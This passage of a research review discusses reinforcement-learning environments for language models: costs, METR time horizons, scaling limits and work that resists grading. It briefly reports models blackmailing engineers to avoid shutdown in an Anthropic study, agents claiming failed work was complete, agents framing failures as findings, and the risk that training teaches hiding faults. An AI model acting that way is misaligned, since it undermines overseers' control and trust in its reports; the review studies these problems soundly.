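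The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) covers the dispute over whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities. Sceptics point to experiments in which it left pass@*k* unchanged or lower at large *k*, while distillation from a stronger model raised it. Others argue that a model can discover new solutions if the tasks are unfamiliar and training lasts long enough. The survey favours the view that training mostly sharpens abilities the model already has but can produce new behaviour on problems at the limit of what it can do.

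*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) tries to reach those problems deliberately. It uses many samples to find problems near the limit of what the model can solve, then has a teacher give a little help on a small number of them. Some rollouts then succeed, and reinforcement learning can make the successful reasoning more common. This improved pass@256 over the untrained model more consistently than ordinary reinforcement learning did. The teacher helped with only a few examples, so much of the spread of the new reasoning must be due to reinforcement learning, even if the reasoning first came from the teacher.

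Environments with adjustable difficulty may help a model learn new skills without a teacher. A model that always fails to sort 20 numbers may sometimes sort five, and mastering each level can prepare it for the next. Zhu and colleagues used a similar progression for images. They first gave the model written descriptions of what it saw, then gradually removed them as the tasks grew larger. The ability-based selection alone raised the 4-billion-parameter model's multi-turn score on held-out environments from 9.5 to 12.2, and adding the progression raised it to 16.8. They did not measure pass@*k*, so it is unclear whether the skills were new.

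For agents, the difference between a new ability and a more reliable one can be small in practice. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and a single mistake ruins it. Training that only raised an agent's success rate on each step from 90% to 99% would raise the share of such tasks it finishes from 12% to 82%. But this training would not help with a task that requires an idea the model almost never produces.

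### Whether good behaviour carries over

The same question arises when developers train a model to behave well. In an earlier study, Anthropic placed models in fictional ethical dilemmas, and some blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared ways to prevent this in Claude models.

Training on scenarios much like the test reduced misbehaviour on that test but did not improve the results of separate audits. In another set of examples, the model gave thoughtful advice to a user facing a dilemma, so any temptation to misbehave fell on the user rather than the model. About 3 million tokens of this advice improved the test score as much as about 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and also improved the audit results.

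Training on documents about the principles Claude should follow, combined with stories about AI systems behaving well, cut the misbehaviour by more than a factor of three, although this material was unrelated to the test scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues also found that good behaviour carried over better after training on a broader range of safety-related environments. Much of this training material was text rather than graded tasks, so the results are stronger evidence about varied training in general than about the number of environments. The results also show that a familiar test can mislead, since the advice and the test-like scenarios would have seemed equally effective judged by the test alone.

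## Costs and the kinds of work that resist automatic grading

Researchers have generated bug-fixing tasks for about 5¢ each and copies of websites for $3.60 each. Laboratories that buy from specialist companies pay thousands of times more. Barber and Denain collected prices from 18 interviewees around the start of 2026.

| Purchase | Reported price |
|---|---|
| Copy of a simple website | About $20,000 |
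| Copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| One task | $200 to $2,000 |
| One especially complex software task | $20,000, but rarely |
| Exclusive use | Four to five times the non-exclusive price |

Several interviewees agreed on the range for ordinary tasks, but the $300,000 figure comes from one person. The prices are also about a year old, and Barber and Denain expected the market to look quite different within a year.

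Part of the price covers quality control. One laboratory researcher complained that "what everyone does is vibe code a buggy website which isn't useful", meaning that a language model writes the site and nobody checks it properly. A bad task also wastes computation, which the environment company Mechanize estimates costs about $2,400 per task.

Suppose half of all $200 tasks are usable, compared with 90% of $2,000 tasks. With $2,400 of computation for each task, a usable one costs ($200 + $2,400) / 0.5 = $5,200 from the cheap supplier and ($2,000 + $2,400) / 0.9 = $4,889 from the expensive one. With only $100 of computation for each task, a usable one costs $600 from the cheap supplier and $2,333 from the expensive one. A laboratory can spot many bad tasks after a few trial rollouts, which also favours the cheap supplier.

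In Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (September 2025), Ryan Greenblatt guessed that the computing for a hard software task costs $10 to $1,000, based on 100 to 1,000 rollouts at $0.10 to $1 each. He argued that a company could reasonably spend a similar amount on building each environment, especially since it can use the environment in several training runs.

Greenblatt estimated that a large AI company could spend $1 billion on environments by giving them 5% of its budget. That would buy 10 million environments at $100 each, a million at $1,000 or 100,000 at $10,000. That September, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. Computation would still cost more. Based on Mechanize's figure, training on a million tasks would take $2.4 billion of computation, and OpenAI's projected spending on research computing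 for 2026 was about $19 billion.

### How to measure whether the spending works

Between June and October 2025, four writers or groups set out different views of how far this kind of training could go. METR's measurements now allow a partial test of those views. Its "time horizon" is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In March 2025 it was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

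The time horizon on METR's tasks, most of which involve software, now doubles about every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold rise per year. METR first reported a doubling time of seven months for 2019 to 2025, which is a 3.3-fold rise per year.

The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. In January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included the uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

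Multiplying task length by the same factor also does not always increase difficulty by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. The tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes older progress look faster than it was, but the best models had already passed this range by March 2025.

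### A leap after 10,000 years of tasks

Barnett and colleagues, who run Mechanize, think training across thousands of varied environments will produce models that adapt quickly to unfamiliar ones. They expect a leap like the one they credit to GPT-3, which could handle many new tasks after seeing a few examples.

Their figure of 10,000 years of human task time starts from DeepSeek-R1, whose reinforcement learning used about 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations and six years' worth of tasks. Matching the largest pretraining runs would take about a thousand times as much computation. With the same number of attempts per task, it would also take about 6,000 years' worth of tasks, and they consider 10,000 the right order of magnitude. Ten times as many attempts per task would cut the task time needed to a tenth, though adding attempts seems to teach a model less than adding environments.

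The six years are continuous work, so 10,000 years counted the same way come to 88 million hours. If the average task took a professional eight hours, a laboratory would need 11 million tasks, which would cost $2.2 billion to $22 billion at the prices above. Greenblatt's million environments would cover about a tenth of the total. The plan therefore depends on much longer tasks or much cheaper ways to make them, such as Mechanize's own proposal to have models replicate existing software.

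The evidence for a leap is weak. Experiments that added environments mostly found gradual gains, but they used a few hundred environments at most, so they can't rule out a leap at a much larger scale. METR's trend has become steeper, which is consistent with faster learning from more tasks but could have other causes. Barnett and colleagues themselves doubt that replicating software would make models good at management or open-ended planning.

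### Better environments as part of the trend

Some people thought that laboratories had so far used poor environments and that good ones would suddenly speed up progress. Greenblatt replied that steady trends come from many separate advances, each of which looks like a breakthrough to the people working on it. Better environments had already driven part of the progress in 2024 and 2025, and any extra effort companies put into them would come from other work that was nearly as useful.

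Progress has since been faster than Greenblatt's forecast. On the existing trend, Greenblatt expected models to complete half of all month-long, easily checked tasks in three years. To go from one-hour tasks in March 2025 to tasks of a working month (167 hours) in September 2028, task length would have to double 7.4 times, or once every 5.7 months. At that rate, it would have reached about 11 hours by November 2026, when METR reported up to 27 hours.

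Other forecasters made the same mistake. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) guessed in January that the horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year. By early March, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours. November's 27 hours is close to the January guess, but it comes from harder tasks.

METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI's own contribution to the research. The estimate doesn't show that better environments caused the acceleration. Some of AI's contribution may consist of building environments, but outsiders can't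 tell how much. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Greenblatt was probably wrong about the pace, but the narrower claim about environments remains untested. DeepSeek believes that its tasks and environments produced nearly all the gains of its reinforcement-learning stage, which is some evidence against that claim.

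### Diminishing returns to computation

The philosopher Toby Ord is more pessimistic about reinforcement learning itself. His *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (October 2025) compares two ways to use computation, based on results OpenAI published for its reasoning models. With 100 times as much computation per answer, the score on the AIME mathematics competition rose from about 20% to 80%. With 100 times as much reinforcement learning, it rose only from about 33% to 66%. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning therefore added about half as many points, so matching the gain from 100 times as much computation per answer would take about 10,000 times as much training.

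The first increases in reinforcement learning were cheap because it was a tiny part of the training budget. Once it costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total training cost by 5.5, from 2 units to 11. Ord concludes that most further gains will have to come from longer reasoning, which costs money every time someone uses the model.

The ratio is rough because it comes from a few models and a test with a maximum score. It also doesn't cover cases where the tasks improve along with the amount of computation. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, a study that used over 400,000 GPU-hours, fitted S-shaped curves to training runs and found that different training recipes level off at different heights, so a straight line through the middle of one curve can't predict what a better recipe would achieve.

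*METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. METR's November figures show no slowdown yet, which is evidence against an early end to progress. Ord could still be right about where the gains come from, because a model can also reach a longer time horizon by using more computation per task.

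### Learning from ordinary text instead

In *How to scale RL to 10^26 FLOPs*, Morris (2025), then working on reinforcement learning at Meta, calls adding more environments "messy and complicated". Nobody knows which skills to train or how to combine them, so developers have to try many mixtures. Running the graders can also leave expensive chips idle. Morris proposes using web text instead. The model reads part of a page, reasons about it, and earns a reward based on how well it then predicts the next words. The page supplies the answer, so nobody has to build an environment or write a grader.

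Morris was right that training on many environments is messy, since they can conflict with one another. But training separate specialist models makes this more manageable, and laboratories have continued to add environments.

Morris lists several problems with the alternative. Some words are so predictable that reasoning adds nothing, and others are impossible to guess. It is unclear how often the model should stop to reason, or how to score a partly correct prediction. Morris offers no experiment and describes the one earlier attempt as a small test on mathematics questions. Predicting text might improve reasoning, but a web page also can't respond to what the model does, so the model gets no practice in running a command, seeing it fail and trying something else.

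### Progress on work that a program can't check

None of the four arguments settles whether training on checkable tasks also improves a model's performance on other work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see "a growing chasm between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks".

Their evidence includes an experiment by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. Kirgis and colleagues took the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers and gave each to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and further credits for experiments. The papers' original authors then reviewed its work as they would a conference submission.

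The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers scored their two papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. The agents tested promising ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented the failures as findings. They dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with over half of the $3,000 unspent. A second system, based on GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same way on one of the questions.

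The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Two papers are also a small sample, and stronger models have come out since. The experiment shows a gap between engineering and research judgement, but showing that the gap is growing would require repeating the measurement at a different time.

METR's update supports the same conclusion about the size of the gap. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues report that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

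Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, argues that people confuse AI being worse at something with AI failing to improve at it. Todd estimates that AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to check, but concedes that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average. The gap between two abilities can grow even while both improve quickly, for example if one improves tenfold each year and the other threefold.

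Results from everyday work are less impressive than METR's. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates of METR-style horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. The tasks differ in many ways besides how easy they are to check, so poor grading can't explain the whole difference.

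### What makes work hard to grade

Some work takes too long to show its value. Todd describes checkability as a matter of degree, and time is one reason it varies. If a laboratory trained a model on research projects like those of Kirgis and colleagues, a group of eight attempts with the same budget would cost up to $24,000 in model use and take six days, for one update on one task. At six days per step, the 10,400 training steps used for R1-Zero would take 171 years.

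Each grade would also carry little information. A pass-or-fail result gives at most one bit, when the model passes half the time, and only 0.14 bits when it passes 2% of the time. Ord notes in the Oxford AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* that a long task can take over a million tokens, in which case the model learns less than one bit per million tokens it writes. One bit about whether a project succeeded may be more useful than many bits about the next word of a web page, but it still takes many tokens to get.

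Grading an early stage of research, such as a proposal, is faster but can reward the wrong thing. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes tests in which reviewers found language models' research ideas more novel than those of human researchers. When experts carried out the ideas, that advantage disappeared, and reviewers rated the finished projects based on human ideas higher. The models dated from 2024 and 2025, but the problem would affect any grader that judged proposals alone.

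For other work, competent people disagree about what is good. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS twice had two committees review the same papers. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. Random disagreements mainly slow training, but a model can learn to satisfy preferences that most reviewers share, such as for confident writing or fashionable methods.

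A grader may also lack context that people in an organisation take for granted. To design a useful evaluation for METR, a model would probably need to know what METR had already tried and which results its staff trust. Builders can put more of this context into the environment. One startup founder told Barber and Denain about a move toward software tasks that include the project's discussions, its issue tracker and a code editor. But some of the context exists only in people's heads, and an expert may not think to put it in a rubric.

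Side effects are hard to grade automatically when they happen outside the environment. Suppose an agent has to get a customer to pay an overdue invoice. A program can confirm that the payment arrived and that no other record changed, but the database won't show that the customer has decided to leave because of the agent's tone. Builders could add a customer simulated by a language model, but the grade would then depend on how realistic the simulation was. Barber and Denain report growing interest in tasks with several exchanges between agent and user.

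The hardest work to grade is work the grader couldn't do or properly check. The reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment had spent months on the same questions, and grading took so much of their time that the study covered only two papers. An agent's judgment of its own work can't replace grading by someone else. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that in tests of ten models with Claude Code, a program for running coding agents, 641 of 849 failed runs (75.5%) ended with a message saying the work was complete.

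Models can do better at criticising research. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, AI reviewers read the agents' drafts over dozens of rounds and never recommended acceptance. They raised many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing course. Automatic review might therefore help to train research skills even before it can certify good research. The reviewers would have to rank the bad drafts correctly, because GRPO can't learn from a group of drafts that all get the same reward. Training against them could also teach the model to hide faults instead of fixing them.

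### Models that build their own environments

If models could build good environments with little help, each task would cost less, and better models could build better environments for training the next models. Language models already write most of the code in many of the pipelines described earlier, but people still design those pipelines and choose the checks.

Greenblatt expected models' help with building environments to grow gradually, because models can assist with mediocre environments long before they can build excellent ones alone. Greenblatt guessed that engineers take a few days to build a new class of high-quality environment. To do this alone, a model might therefore need a time horizon of at least 24 hours at 80% reliability, which Greenblatt expected in "maybe like 3 years", or around September 2028.

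METR's 27-hour figure doesn't meet this threshold, because it is the length of task that a model completes only half the time. The horizon at 80% success is shorter. Suppose it is a fifth as long, or 5.4 hours. Reaching 24 hours would then take 2.2 more doublings, or about eight months at the current pace, until mid-2027. If horizons on real work are 33 times shorter than on METR's tasks, as Naam's comparison with OpenAI suggests, another five doublings would be needed, which would add 18 months and move the date to early 2029. The date would be later still if horizons on real work continue to grow more slowly.

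A time horizon is also weak evidence of whether an environment is any good. A program can confirm that the code runs, that the reference solution passes and that an empty attempt fails, but not that the task teaches something useful, which may become clear only after a training run. Building an environment is therefore partly slow, hard-to-judge work, the kind models are worst at. SPADE's designer, for example, kept repeating one task when it had no outside documents, and METR's staff rejected every evaluation that models designed for them.

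Models will probably take over first in areas like software repair, where these checks cover most of what matters. In research or management, someone has to decide what counts as a good result before a model can build tasks that reward that result.
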